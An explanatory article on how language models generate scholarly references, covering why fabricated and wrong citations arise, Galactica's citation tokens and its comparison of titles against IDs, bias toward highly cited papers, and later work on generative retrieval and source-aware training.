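# Citation generation in language models: citation tokens, title and ID references, and fabricated references

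## How a language model writes a reference

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Researchers and students ask such models for scholarly references and get them complete with authors, year, title, journal and page numbers. Some of these are *fabricated references*, meaning that the works they describe do not exist. Most papers on the subject call them "hallucinated".

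Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, reports a typical fabricated reference. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was asked for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently they bought, how often they buy and how much they spend. It returned a made-up 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, titled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", and placed it on pages 1 to 10 of volume 12, issue 1 of a real marketing journal.

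### One token after another

A model predicts text in fragments called *tokens*. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a digit, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model for science, built at Meta, that has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and splits all numbers into single digits, so it writes "2010" in four steps. Other models split text differently. An uncommon surname such as Chitturi usually takes several tokens.

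At each step the model takes in all the text so far, the user's request included, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure picks one token, usually by a weighted lottery whose randomness depends on a setting, the sampling temperature. The program appends the chosen token to the text and the computation starts again. The probability of a whole reference is therefore a product:

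P(reference) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where t₁ to tₙ are its tokens, and every factor also depends on the request.

Applied to the marketing article, this goes roughly as follows. The first token has to open a surname, and many surnames would do. Once "Chitturi" stands in the text, a comma and an initial are nearly certain, because the request asked for that style. "Raghunathan" is now a likelier second author than most, since Niimi found both surnames on one real paper. The title opens with "RFM and CLV", words that Niimi traced to the title of a different real paper. The rest of the title and the numbers match nothing, but they look exactly like the end of a journal reference. At no step does anything consult a catalogue, and ordinary generation never goes back to revise a token once it is out. (Niimi's view that several genuine records merged here is an inference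 from the resemblance. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so nobody outside can check it.)

A vocabulary also includes *special tokens*, symbols that designers add to mark structure rather than to represent words. One marks the end of a document, and chat systems use others to mark whose turn it is. Taylor and colleagues added a pair of *citation tokens*, which mark the start and end of a reference. The model predicts special tokens in the same way as any other token. Because these symbols never appear by accident in ordinary prose, software reading the output can find each reference without guesswork. The markers don't indicate whether the work cited between them exists.

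### Regular form, arbitrary content

References follow a nearly fixed format of surname, initial, year, title, venue and numbers. This pattern appears constantly in training data, and a model learns it early. The content, however, has to match one exact string. Unlike a fact, a title can't be paraphrased and stay correct, because the new wording would be the title of a different paper or of none.

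In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine models write 108,000 references from memory on 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles. Citation style made no measurable difference to the error rate. On a smaller sample, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct followed the required output format every time. It also produced more fully correct references than any other model, but when asked for five at a time, it got the title right in only 45.8% of cases, the authors in 16.0%, and every field in 10.5%.

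Language models get references wrong partly because the chance of an error grows with each token. Suppose forty tokens of a reference carry content that the model cannot infer from the format, and the model gives the correct token a probability of 95% each time. That rate would be excellent in prose, but the probability of getting all forty tokens right is only 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

References also give a model little to learn from. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, contrast spelling, which follows patterns that carry over from one word to the next, with birthdays, where knowing a thousand doesn't help with the next. Titles fall in between, because a topic narrows down the likely words without fixing them. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chat models for the title of Kalai's own doctoral dissertation, the answers were "Boosting, Online Algorithms,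 and Other Topics in Machine Learning", "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games". All three are wrong, though plausible for a computer scientist in his field. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, found that when they repeated their requests, references to real papers tended to come back, while invented ones tended to change.

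For most papers, the exact string is rare in training data. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, assembled records of 1.92 million English-language papers and found that 36.9% had two citations or fewer. They searched two open training corpora for a sample of titles paired with first authors and found an average of close to zero matches for the least cited papers. They also gave three models a title and a year and asked for the authors. Their error score is the share of wrong or missing names among all the distinct names in the true and generated lists. For papers with at most two citations, it exceeded 0.98 in every model. For the most cited papers, it fell to 0.36 in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and to 0.17 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt did not allow "I don't know" as an answer, so these error rates include forced guesses.

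Niimi checked 100 references from GPT-4.1 by hand and found that titles and first authors became accurate at fairly modest citation counts, whereas co-authors and journal names started to improve only at around 1,000 citations. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count. Niimi infers that the model fills in a year typical of the topic, but the prompt may be a simpler explanation. Niimi requested "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023, and the four faulty references that Niimi compares with the true records are all dated 2023.

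A model can also get the record of a frequently mentioned work wrong. One of those four lists the same authors as a famous paper on generative adversarial networks, a method for generating images, and gives the journal of the paper's 2020 version. But its title, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", belongs to neither version. The model seems to have merged several well-known works with near-identical titles.

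### From memory or from a document

The model produced all of these references from its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold whatever the model retains of its training text. This is *citing from memory*. The alternative is *citing from retrieved documents*, in which a search runs first, software places the results in the model's input, and the model refers to one of them. Taylor and colleagues chose memory for Galactica. They wrote that weights can associate ideas across a whole literature but may also blend separate pieces of information.

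In the second arrangement, the correct string is already in the input and the model only has to copy it, but it does not always do so. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for a complete bibliography entry for each. The models ran a search for 97.4% of the entries, but only 50.9% of all entries were fully correct. Often a model found the right paper but then wrote the entry from memory instead of copying the search result. The models got 92.7% of fields right for popular papers and 65.0% for very recent ones, a gap that Rao and Callison-Burch attribute largely to reliance on memory. Some of the gap must come from search services that had not yet indexed the newest papers, as they acknowledge for the 2026 papers in artificial intelligence. Knowing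 that a system has a search tool is therefore not enough to tell where a given reference came from.

### What can go wrong

Fabrication is the best-known failure, and the marketing article is an example. Another failure is the *wrong reference*, which names a real work other than the one requested. Rao and Callison-Burch asked GPT-5 for a paper titled "Impact of relapse site on oncological outcomes after radical nephroureterectomy". GPT-5 returned an entry for a different study of the same operation, with the same first author and year but in another journal. Every detail of such an entry can match a database record. A reference can be wrong in this sense only if the request has one right answer, which a request for "some papers on RFM analysis" does not.

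An *unsupported citation* correctly describes a real work that does not support the claim it is cited for. For example, a sentence might say that a drug halves the risk of stroke but cite a real trial that measured only blood pressure. Checking a bibliographic database won't reveal the error, so someone has to read the trial. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) covers only unsupported citations, not invented references.

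A reference to a real work with a detail wrong is a borderline case. In the same tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, Gemini 3 Flash gave the correct title, authors, year and venue of a 2012 conference paper, but gave its pages as 539–547 instead of 548–556. Few readers would call that a fabrication. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe harder cases in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*: the exact title of a cardiovascular study with an identifier that leads to an orthodontics paper, or a correct first author followed by invented co-authors.

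Studies draw the line through this territory in different places. Take a reference with the right title and authors but a year that is off by five:

- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of the computing education literature, would not count it as hallucinated, because its rule requires that repeated manual searches fail to find the work.
- Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, sort references into exact matches, minor hallucinations and major ones, and a real paper with a false year is minor.
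- Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, list a wrong year among their types of hallucination, provided the gap is larger than the usual delay between preprint and publication.
- *CiteBART* (2024) treats any generated citation as hallucinated if it is missing from the citation list of the dataset in use. The false year fails that test, and so would a flawless reference to a real paper outside the list.

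The reported failure rate depends heavily on what a study counts as a fabricated reference. Topaz and colleagues classed 55.4% of 24,518 model responses as fabricated, meaning that the title matched no indexed paper. Only 14.9% were correct in every field they checked, so the same data give a failure rate of either 55% or 85% (the second figure includes a few refusals to answer). Niimi scored the adversarial networks reference as a real paper with faulty details, but a strict title match would very probably have classed it as fabricated. Percentages from two studies can't be compared without checking what each study counted.

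### Implementation or memory

One explanation for fabricated references is that they result from choices that builders and users can change. Token sampling may be too random, short codes may identify papers better than titles do, or the system may lack a step that looks the work up. The other explanation is that citing from memory is itself the problem. A model that has to reproduce an exact string it saw once or never in training will produce something plausible instead, whatever the settings.

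Adding a database lookup is an engineering choice, and often an easy one. But the model then copies the reference from the database instead of recalling it, so a lookup that works is weak evidence that the model could have been made to produce correct references from memory.

A model may have the information in memory even when it can't recall it. Zhong and colleagues turned their author question into a multiple-choice test with four complete author lists. Even for papers with two citations or fewer, GPT-4o picked the true list with 79% accuracy after correction for guessing, although it could almost never write that list unaided. They conclude that most failures come from poor recall rather than missing knowledge. GPT-4o may have picked some of the lists because the names suited the topic, since its accuracy fell when a wrong option swapped in a real collaborator of the first author, though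 it stayed far above chance. If the conclusion is even partly right, better ways of retrieving what the weights store might help, and memory is less limited than the free-recall scores suggest.

Several kinds of evidence can help decide between the two answers, but each has limits. Training experiments, such as Galactica's comparison of titles with ID codes, can isolate the effect of one design decision, but only at the model sizes tested. Changing the temperature without changing the weights shows how much of the problem comes from random sampling. Theory can prove a minimum error rate for idealised models, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) does, but real references may not meet the assumptions. Probing looks for signs that a model's answers or internal states separate real references from invented ones, the subject of *Do Language Models Know When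 They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal et al., 2023). Experiments that restrict a model to a list of real documents can rule out fabricated references, but the model can still cite a real document for a claim it doesn't support.

Audits count citation failures in model output or in published papers. They measure how common the problem is but reveal little about its cause, and the counts can be wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers led to no digital object. The second version traced each of these citations back to the surveys' source files and withdrew the figure, which had come from errors in the checking.

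## Galactica's citation tokens and the test of titles against IDs

Meta released Galactica in November 2022 in five sizes, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. Citing papers was one of its intended uses. In *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* (2024), Taylor, who led the project, told the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the team had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers. Writers who wanted a reference would prompt the model for one. The model therefore had to cite from memory at any point in running text, and the team prepared its training data for this.

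### From bibliography numbers to titles

Galactica's training text contained 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from scientific papers. Taylor and colleagues count 48 million papers, but about 40 million are only abstracts. Abstracts seldom cite anything, so the model must have learned to cite mostly from the roughly eight million full texts. The team filtered the full papers it took from Semantic Scholar, a large research index. It dropped psychology, economics, history, philosophy and several other fields, all non-English papers, and any journal whose papers averaged less than one citation each. This removed much obscure work.

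In a published paper, a citation is usually a pointer, such as a number in brackets, to an entry in the bibliography. A model trained on the raw text would learn to write plausible numbers, but such numbers mean nothing outside the paper they came from. The team therefore replaced these pointers with *global identifiers*, strings that stand for the same cited work wherever it appears in the corpus. The program GROBID extracted titles, authors and citations from PDF files, and the team combined its output with the papers' LaTeX source where available. To match the extracted entries to known works, the team built on existing indexes such as Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. Taylor told Lambert that these indexes left lots of gaps to fill.

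In the released models, the identifier is the work's title followed by its first author's surname, placed between the citation tokens [START_REF] and [END_REF]. Taylor and colleagues give an example from "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The words "long short-term memory" are followed by [START_REF], the title "Long Short-Term Memory", the surname Hochreiter and [END_REF].

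This format leaves out the year, the journal, the page numbers and all the co-authors. Galactica's references therefore have fewer tokens to get wrong, which makes its scores hard to compare with those of later chat models. (The titles themselves were not always clean. A protein record that Taylor and colleagues print as a sample of the training data cites a title ending in "procollage", presumably for "procollagen".)

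Training adjusted the weights to make each true next token more probable, in references as in any other text. The model predicts the first token of a title from the sentence that calls for the citation. After training on enough papers, a passage about recurrent networks followed by a start token makes the title of Hochreiter's paper likely. The team trained the released models on about 4.25 passes through the corpus, so even a work cited only once came up about four times.

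### Prompts that end in an open reference

In the training text, a title always follows the start token, so ending a prompt with this token makes a title far more probable than any other kind of continuation. The model has no separate citation mode. The project's usage guide, which Ecosyste.ms' *Model API for GALACTICA* reproduces, gives the prompt "The Transformer architecture [START_REF]". The 6.7-billion-parameter model continues with "Attention is All you Need, Vaswani", writes the end token and then explains what the architecture does.

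The model can also begin a reference without being prompted for one. Given the start of a sentence about why transformers replaced an older design, it wrote a few lines on attention, then a start token and the title "Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate". The printed output ends at "Bahdan", partway through the surname Bahdanau.

Longer prompts contain more clues. Taylor and colleagues took one long prompt from a 2015 paper on numerical integration. The passage states that two methods, FW and FWLS, converge faster than random sampling, and it ends with a start token. Galactica completed it with "On the Equivalence between Herding and Conditional Gradient Algorithms, Bach". This is a real paper and a sensible choice, because FW stands for Frank–Wolfe, an algorithm also known as the conditional gradient method. But the prompt also contained a reference to Bach's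 "On the Equivalence between Kernel Quadrature Rules and Random Feature Expansions", so Galactica could have copied the surname and the first four words of its answer.

### How often the predictions were right

Taylor and colleagues measured accuracy on three sets of questions. The first paired 644 machine learning concepts, such as the image-recognition method ResNet, with the papers that introduced them. These came from Papers with Code, a website the same team ran. The second did the same for 110 concepts from other fields, such as the Breit–Wigner distribution in physics. Both sets used a stock prompt like "In this paper we use ResNet method" followed by the start token. For the third set, the team sampled 1,000 references from arXiv papers kept out of training and collected 1,869 passages that cite them. The prompt was the text before each citation.

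| Model or search method | Machine learning concepts (644) | Other concepts (110) | Passages from papers (1,869) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica 125M | 7.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Galactica 1.3B | 18.5% | 45.5% | 15.9% |
| Galactica 6.7B | 32.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% |
| Galactica 30B | 44.7% | 66.4% | 31.5% |
| Galactica 120B | 51.9% | 69.1% | 36.6% |
| Sparse retrieval | 30.9% | 17.3% | 5.3% |
| Dense retrieval, as released | 16.4% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
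| Dense retrieval, fine-tuned | 27.6% | 11.8% | 8.2% |

Accuracy rose with every increase in model size on all three sets. The second set has only 110 concepts, though, so the gain from 66.4% to 69.1% between the two largest models amounts to three more concepts and could easily be chance.

The passages are the hardest set and the closest to what an Overleaf user would have needed. Even the largest model missed the cited work in nearly two-thirds of cases. Some of the wrong answers may still have been usable, because several papers can often support the same sentence and the test accepted only the one the original author chose. Others may have been invented, but the published scores for these three sets do not separate fabricated references from real papers that did not match.

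The machine learning score of 51.9% is a poor guide to Galactica's performance on concepts that no site like Papers with Code describes. Papers with Code supplied the test, and Galactica's training text included 13,430 documents from the site, some of them reworded as questions and answers of the form "What is [method]?". The model had therefore probably trained on descriptions of many test concepts, which is legitimate in a test of memory. The passages came from papers the model had not trained on, so they are a fairer sample of ordinary citing.

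The last three rows of the table are search methods. *Sparse* retrieval matches words. The team used the search engine Elasticsearch on an index of each reference's title, abstract and snippets of the text that cites it. *Dense* retrieval turns the query and each reference's title and abstract into lists of numbers and returns the reference whose list is closest to the query's. The team used the Contriever model, both as released and after further training on 10 million pairs of passages and cited papers.

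On the passages, the largest Galactica model was right more than four times as often as the best search method. Taylor and colleagues call this an important result because researchers currently find literature with such methods. But the comparison suits a language model fairly well. Thousands of papers mention ResNet, and matching words does little to single out the one that introduced it. Galactica was trained on text in which the name is repeatedly followed by that paper's title. Neither kind of search used citation counts, and one that did would probably have done better on the concept questions. A search engine also returns only works in its index, so none of its errors are fabricated references.

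### The pull of well-known papers

A citation tool can be accurate on average and still favour famous papers. Taylor told Lambert that the team's main worry about the Overleaf plan was a "rich get richer" dynamic, which would arise if the tool kept suggesting the most cited work.

To check for this, Taylor and colleagues took the passages from the accuracy test and looked up how often each correct reference and each predicted reference appeared in the whole corpus. This gives two sets of counts, which they compared using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

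D = maxₓ | F_true(x) − F_pred(x) |

Here F_true(x) is the share of correct references that appear at most x times in the corpus, and F_pred(x) is the same share for predicted references. The distance D is the largest gap between the two at any value of x. If 60% of the correct references appear 100 times or fewer but only 40% of the predicted ones do, the gap at x = 100 is 0.2, so D is at least 0.2. D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

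Small models leaned towards popular papers, and the distance from the human pattern shrank as the models grew. But D compares only the overall mix of citations, so a model that cited exactly the right papers in the wrong places would score a perfect 0 with no correct predictions. Fabricated references also complicate the measure, because invented titles never appear in the corpus. If the comparison included them, they would have counted as extremely unpopular papers and hidden some of the bias towards popular papers. Taylor and colleagues don't explain how they handled invented titles.

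Some bias remained at 120 billion parameters, and the paper concludes that the model would probably need additional machinery before production use. The official model card, Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, repeats the point and adds that hallucination is worst for less popular and less cited concepts. Taylor also told Lambert that the model sometimes cited a general review when it had no specific paper to cite. Lambert suspected that this came from the training data, and human authors do the same.

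Later models still have this bias. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like the passage test on six newer models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They removed the citing sentences from 1,746 language-processing papers published in 2025, gave each model the sentences on either side, and asked it to fill the gaps with real papers. The papers the models named had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the human authors' choices. The bias was stronger where the human author disagreed or competed with the cited work, since people tend to pick recent, little-known papers for that purpose.

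Timing may explain part of this gap. The test papers appeared after the models' training ended, so their authors could cite new work that the models had never seen, and older papers have had more time to collect citations. The ratios also cover only references that Liu and colleagues could match to a database, which were 86.7% of the human authors' references and between 39.5% and 81.9% of the models'.

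Another audit, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), found that the median confirmed reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with medians of 50 to 100 in the fields concerned. The two models that fabricated most had the lowest medians for confirmed references. Ten models are too few to establish a rule, but one would expect this pattern if trying to cite less famous papers leads models to invent references more often.

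### A benchmark that favours keyword search

In a citation recommendation benchmark from December 2024, Galactica models of up to 6.7 billion parameters scored well below the baseline, BM25, a standard keyword formula that scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. This is nearly the opposite of the result in Galactica's own comparison with search. The benchmark draws on two Semantic Scholar datasets, S2ORC and S2AG, and groups its test passages by features of the citing text and of the cited paper.

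Their size cannot be the whole explanation, because in Meta's tests the 6.7-billion-parameter model already beat keyword search on all three sets, by 23.0% to 5.3% on the passages. Meta's keyword method was not unusual either, since Elasticsearch uses BM25 by default.

The scoring is one difference. Meta counted only the single reference that the model wrote. The benchmark uses recall and mean reciprocal rank, which *CiteBART* explains for the same kind of task. Recall@10 is the share of passages for which the right paper is anywhere in the top ten suggestions. Mean reciprocal rank rewards a high position:

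MRR = (1/U) × Σ 1/rankᵢ

where U is the number of passages and rankᵢ is the position of the right paper for passage i. First place earns 1, third place earns 1/3, and a paper missing from the list earns nothing. Both measures suit a search engine, which can always return ten real candidates. A language model has to write ten different titles, and each one must match a record.

The set of candidate papers probably matters more. *CiteBART* points out that retrieval systems use the titles and abstracts of the candidates, whereas a generative model has only the passage. Keyword search also gets easier as the collection gets smaller, because fewer wrong papers share words with the query. Meta's search engine had to pick from every reference in Galactica's corpus, and a benchmark collection is normally much smaller. If a generative model gives the title of a suitable paper outside the collection,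 the answer counts as a miss.

Prompt format may also have hurt Galactica. Its usage guide, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, warns that good results depend on the correct prompts. In Meta's passages, earlier citations already appeared as full titles between citation tokens, but text from another dataset normally would not have that form. The two results are compatible. Galactica beat search when search had a very large index and one chance to be right, and most people don't use a search engine that way.

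### Two models, two kinds of identifier

The accuracy tests all used titles. Before choosing titles, Taylor and colleagues had also considered giving each paper an alphanumeric ID. They compared the two options by training two models of 6.7 billion parameters, one on text that cited papers by title and the other on text that cited them by ID.

They then tested both on 1,705 names of machine learning methods and 4,735 names of datasets from Papers with Code. The prompt was the name and a start token. For ResNet, the title model should answer "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition, He", and the ID model should give that paper's code. An answer could be correct, fabricated (for an ID, a code that belongs to no paper) or wrong. The results for methods, grouped by how often the data mention the right paper, were:

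| Mentions of the right paper | Titles: correct | Titles: fabricated | Titles: wrong | IDs: correct | IDs: fabricated | IDs: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 54.5% | 31.7% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 94.7% |
| 2–4 | 30.4% | 38.6% | 31.1% | 9.3% | 4.0% | 86.7% |
| 5–9 | 36.3% | 29.5% | 34.2% | 17.9% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| 10–24 | 43.0% | 15.8% | 41.2% | 38.8% | 3.0% | 58.2% |
| 25–49 | 53.4% | 8.7% | 37.9% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 56.3% |
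| 50–99 | 64.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% | 60.6% | 1.4% | 38.0% |
| 100–499 | 64.6% | 8.3% | 27.1% | 63.5% | 1.0% | 35.4% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% |

For papers with a single mention, more than half of the title model's answers were fabricated, compared with almost none of the ID model's. Fabrication rates alone therefore favor IDs, but the ID model was hardly ever right about these papers and nearly always gave the ID of some other real paper.

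A program can look up a title or ID and discard it if no such paper exists, but it is harder for the program to detect that a real paper is the wrong one. A fair comparison of titles and IDs should therefore be based on the references that remain after this check.

Take 1,000 methods whose papers have one mention each. The title model gives 138 correct references, 545 fabricated ones and 317 wrong ones. Discarding the fabrications leaves 455, of which 138 are correct:

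13.8 / (100 − 54.5) = 13.8 / 45.5 ≈ 30%

The ID model gives 18 correct references, 35 fabricated ones and 947 wrong ones. After the same check 965 remain, and only 18 of them are correct:

1.8 / (100 − 3.5) = 1.8 / 96.5 ≈ 2%

With titles, a user would see a little over two wrong references for each correct one. With IDs, it would be more than fifty. The same calculation for every group, and for the datasets as well, gives these shares of correct references among those that survive the check:

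| Mentions of the right paper | Methods: titles | Methods: IDs | Datasets: titles | Datasets: IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| 2–4 | 50% | 10% | 12% | 1% |
| 5–9 | 51% | 18% | 31% | 3% |
| 10–24 | 51% | 40% | 41% | 9% |
| 25–49 | 58% | 44% | 61% | 25% |
| 50–99 | 72% | 61% | 71% | 45% |
| 100–499 | 70% | 64% | 70% | 64% |
| 500 or more | 79% | 79% | 87% | 84% |

Titles do better in every row except the last one for methods, where titles and IDs are equal. But the check does not add any correct references. After it, more than half of the requests for methods with one mention get no answer. Of the answers that remain, 70% are wrong for methods with one mention and 96% for datasets with one mention. The calculation also assumes a perfect lookup. A real one would let some fabrications through and reject some genuine papers over small differences in wording.

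### Why titles help, and why IDs hide the failure

Many of the words in a paper's title are related to the text that calls for the citation. The "Res" in ResNet, for example, is short for "Residual", which appears in the paper's title. In the Frank–Wolfe example, the topic came from the passage, and the surname and opening words came from an earlier reference. The model can therefore predict part of a title it has barely memorised. It can't do this with an arbitrary code, because knowing that a paper is about image recognition doesn't help it predict whether the code begins with a 4 or a K. It has to have learned the exact link between the name and the code.

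Titles probably have another advantage. A paper or its abstract normally begins with the title, so the model can learn the title there as well as from citations. An ID may appear only where another paper cites the work. If so, the ID model has only one place to learn the ID of a paper that is cited once.

The datasets fit this explanation reasonably well. For papers with one mention, the title model was right about 13.8% of the methods but only 1.4% of the datasets. Many datasets first appear in papers about something else, with titles that don't contain the dataset's name, so the prompt would give fewer clues. (This is a guess. Dataset names may simply be harder for other reasons.)

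The feature that helps titles also produces the fabrications, because words that suit the context can combine into a title that nobody has used. Codes offer much less to recombine. A model that hasn't strongly linked a name to the right code will tend to write a code that appeared often in training, which belongs to a real and probably popular paper. The fabrication rate also depends on how many of the possible codes are in use. If every code of a given length belonged to some paper, a model that wrote such codes at random would never fabricate a reference, but almost every answer would be wrong. The ID model's low fabrication rate is therefore poor evidence that it had learned the literature better.

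The difference between the two models shrinks to about one percentage point for methods with 100 to 499 mentions. When a name appears next to the same ID hundreds of times in training, a model can memorise the pair, and the clues in a title no longer add much.

This is mixed evidence on whether fabricated references are a fault of implementation. The choice of identifier made a large difference for rare papers, nearly eightfold for methods with a single mention. But the better option still got about six out of seven of them wrong, and the option with few fabrications mostly replaced them with wrong references. Meta chose titles for the released models, and Taylor later attributed the public demo's fabricated references mainly to a raised sampling temperature.

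The experiment was narrow. Taylor and colleagues trained only one model for each kind of identifier, all at one size, so we don't know how much the results would vary between training runs. All the test names come from machine learning, where many methods have catchy names that reappear in titles, so titles might have less of an advantage in medicine or history. The prompts also contained only a name, and the added context in a real passage could help titles further.

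Some groups are also very small. The percentages for methods with 500 or more mentions fit a group of 14, with each model answering 11 correctly and 3 incorrectly. If that is the group's size, the 95% confidence interval around 78.6% runs from roughly 49% to 95%, and the exact tie is weak evidence that the models are equally accurate. Taylor and colleagues write that titles are more prone to hallucination "at lower scales", but they report fabrication rates only for the 6.7-billion-parameter models, so we don't know how many references the 120-billion-parameter model invented.

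## Later experiments that train models to name their sources

Galactica learned to cite from citations that human authors had already written, but most text has none. A web page or news story may be the only record of a fact and still appear in no bibliography. Later researchers therefore tried a more general method, which grew out of research on search engines. They gave every training document an identifier and trained the model to produce that identifier along with whatever it had learned from the document.

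### Search engines without an index

In *Transformer Memory as a Differentiable Search Index*, Tay, Tran and colleagues (2022) stored a search index in a language model's weights instead of the usual database. They trained models from Google's T5 family to read a question and write the identifier of the Wikipedia article that answers it. Researchers call this approach *generative retrieval*.

Training mixed two tasks. In one, the model read the opening of an article and wrote its identifier. In the other, it read a question and wrote the identifier of the right article. Training on questions alone did not work, because nothing then linked the identifiers to text the model had read. The direction of the first task also mattered. On a collection of 86,000 articles, a model that learned to go from article to identifier put the right article first for about 13.5% of questions, while one that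 learned only to go from identifier to article never did.

Tay and colleagues tried three kinds of identifier:

- An *atomic* identifier is a single new token in the vocabulary that stands for one document.
- A plain number, such as 42915, has no connection with the content. The model writes it out like ordinary text.
- A meaning-based number comes from sorting the collection. Software splits the articles into ten groups by similarity, and the group supplies the first digit. It then splits each group again for the next digit, until no group has more than 100 articles. Articles on related subjects therefore share their opening digits.

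With 228,000 articles, a model of 11 billion parameters ranked the right article first for 40.4% of questions when it used meaning-based numbers, compared with 24.0% for atomic identifiers and 23.8% for plain numbers. Dense retrieval with a model of the same size scored 24.3%. With 86,000 articles, however, all three kinds of identifier scored between 25% and 28%, with plain numbers slightly ahead.

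These collections are small for a search engine. *How Does Generative Retrieval Scale to Millions of Passages?* (Pradeep, Hui and colleagues, 2023) tested collections of up to 8.8 million short passages. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank over the top ten results, multiplied by 100. The generative model is T5-Base, one of the smaller versions of T5, with atomic identifiers and 40 machine-written practice questions per passage.

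| Method | 100,000 passages | 1 million | 8.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative retrieval | 80.3 | 55.8 | 24.2 |
| Dense retrieval | 83.2 | 60.7 | 34.8 |
| Keyword search | 65.3 | 41.3 | 18.4 |

A larger collection contains more near-misses, so every method gets worse, but generative retrieval lost more than its rivals. It started 3 points behind dense retrieval and ended more than 10 behind. Larger versions of T5, with plain numbers as identifiers, closed only part of the gap. The version with 3 billion parameters scored 26.7, but the one with 11 billion scored only 24.3. Meaning-based numbers in their basic form scored 11.8 on the full collection, below the 13.3 of plain numbers.

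Practice with questions helped most. People had asked a training question about only 5.8% of the 8.8 million passages, so Pradeep and colleagues had another model write 40 questions for each passage. On the smallest collection, adding such questions raised the score with plain numbers as identifiers from 23.9 to 77.7. A model that can produce a passage's identifier from its text evidently needs further training to produce it from a question. Increasing the number of questions per passage from 40 to 100 helped further, and the model in the table reached 82.4 on that collection, almost level with dense retrieval.

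Fewer than one in twenty of the candidate identifiers that the models generated belonged to no document. Like these models, Galactica's ID model produced few fabricated references but many wrong ones.

### From finding a document to citing it

A generative retrieval system only identifies a document, which a separate program must read to answer the question, whereas a model that cites from memory must state the fact and name its source itself. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a model to do both in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They used 100,000 short documents about invented people, so the facts could not have been in the model's earlier training data.

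Each document combined facts about two to four people, such as where they studied or worked, and no fact appeared in more than one document. Its identifier was made of the first three letters of each person's surname, with the surnames in random order. For example, a document about Marleigh Austin, Isaiah Brown, Lora Johnston and Kyle Goodwin had the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh". As in Galactica, two learned special tokens marked the start and end of the identifier.

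The model, TinyLlama, has 1.1 billion parameters. Its training began with ten passes through all the documents, followed by *instruction tuning*, which is further training on sample requests with the desired responses. A typical sample paired the question "Where does Lora Johnston work?" with the answer "Microsoft Teams" and the identifier above. The samples covered only half of the documents, and the main test used questions about the other half, so the model had to cite documents that had not appeared in any citation example.

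Success depended heavily on where the identifier appeared in the training text. Khalifa and colleagues compared four arrangements: no identifier, one at the beginning of the document, one at the end, and one after every sentence. A single identifier in either position gave poor results on the test half. They argue that an identifier at the end becomes linked to the whole document, whereas a test question supplies only one fact. With an identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. It therefore gave both the right answer and the right source about 42% of the time (0.888 × 0.473).

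Repetition made the training text about 80% longer, so the team also tried putting the identifier only at the end of each document. They trained the model to answer, recite the rest of the document, and then write the identifier. Asked where Joslyn Valdez studied, the model would answer "Harvard University", continue with the document's next sentence, about Ellie Kemp's career at Apple and Oracle, and finish with "bus-kem-val". The recitation recreates the conditions under which the model learned the identifier. This method worked reasonably well but made answers longer.

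Two details of the training were essential. The first was blocking attention between documents. Training software usually packs several short documents into one sequence to use the hardware efficiently, but the model can then see neighbouring documents when it predicts an identifier, and it links the identifier to their facts as well. This badly damaged attribution in early runs. The second was *data augmentation*, in this case training on three copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. This helped the model connect a fact with its source, while copying facts into other, randomly chosen documents improved the answers but not the citations.

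The surname in the question can reveal only a little about the identifier, because the team drew on 557 surnames and each one should fit roughly 500 of the 100,000 documents. The model also predicted very different lists of identifiers for different people with the same surname. The best evidence comes from a version with random eight-digit codes, which contain no hint of the surname. The model still chose the right code for 39.8% of its correct answers, so a small model can learn arbitrary links between facts and sources.

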